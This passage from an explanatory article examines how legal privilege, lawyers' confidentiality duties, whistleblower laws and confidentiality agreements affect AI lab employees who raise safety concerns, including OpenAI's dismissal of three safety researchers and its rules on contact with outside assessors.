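Lawyers have a professional duty of confidentiality that is broader than privilege. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adapted, permit a lawyer to reveal information to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm". California permits disclosure only when the lawyer reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent a criminal act likely to cause such harm. Releasing an unsafe model might not be a crime, so a California lawyer who knew about the 40 dangerous answers might have no right to warn the state, but could urge the company's directors to stop the release.

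Courts have been stricter with lawyers who use a client's secrets to bring a case against the client than with those who sue over being fired. In 2013 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a fraud suit against Quest Diagnostics because the former general counsel of Unilab, which Quest had acquired, had revealed more than was necessary to prevent a crime. By contrast, a federal judge in California let Sanford Wadler, Bio-Rad's former general counsel, use privileged material to argue that the company had fired him for reporting suspected bribery. A jury ruled for Wadler in 2017, though the Ninth Circuit later overturned part of the verdict.

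### Broader protection in Congress and Europe

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people than SB 53. As introduced, it would protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff when they report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, the legislation will have to be reintroduced.

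Even if Congress banned retaliation, it would need to state separately whether an employee may give a privileged document to a regulator and whether the regulator may use it.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act, including contractors and former workers. The directive does not change the rules on legal privilege. But if the *Akzo* rule applies to AI, a report written by in-house lawyers would not be privileged against the Commission.

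### Confidentiality agreements and the OpenAI dismissals

Confidentiality agreements probably affect most AI researchers more than privilege does, because most will never handle a lawyer's memo. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. OpenAI released former employees from the terms.

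Researchers at Google DeepMind have also asked for release from confidentiality terms. A release would remove the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract, but it would not necessarily allow them to reveal legal advice, because the privilege over that advice belongs to the company.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR,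 and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, they said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dispute is about confidentiality rules, not privilege. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. But the case exposes a gap in SB 53. The act probably does not protect an employee who takes a concern to METR, even one about a catastrophic risk, because METR is not a government authority or a manager.

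OpenAI's November agreements give the company more control over conversations between assessors and its employees. NPR reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

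These rules make clear to employees which conversations are allowed, and they reduce the risk that an assessor will publish a mistake or a rumour. They also prevent an employee who distrusts management from raising a concern with Apollo in private. If OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may never learn what the employee reported.
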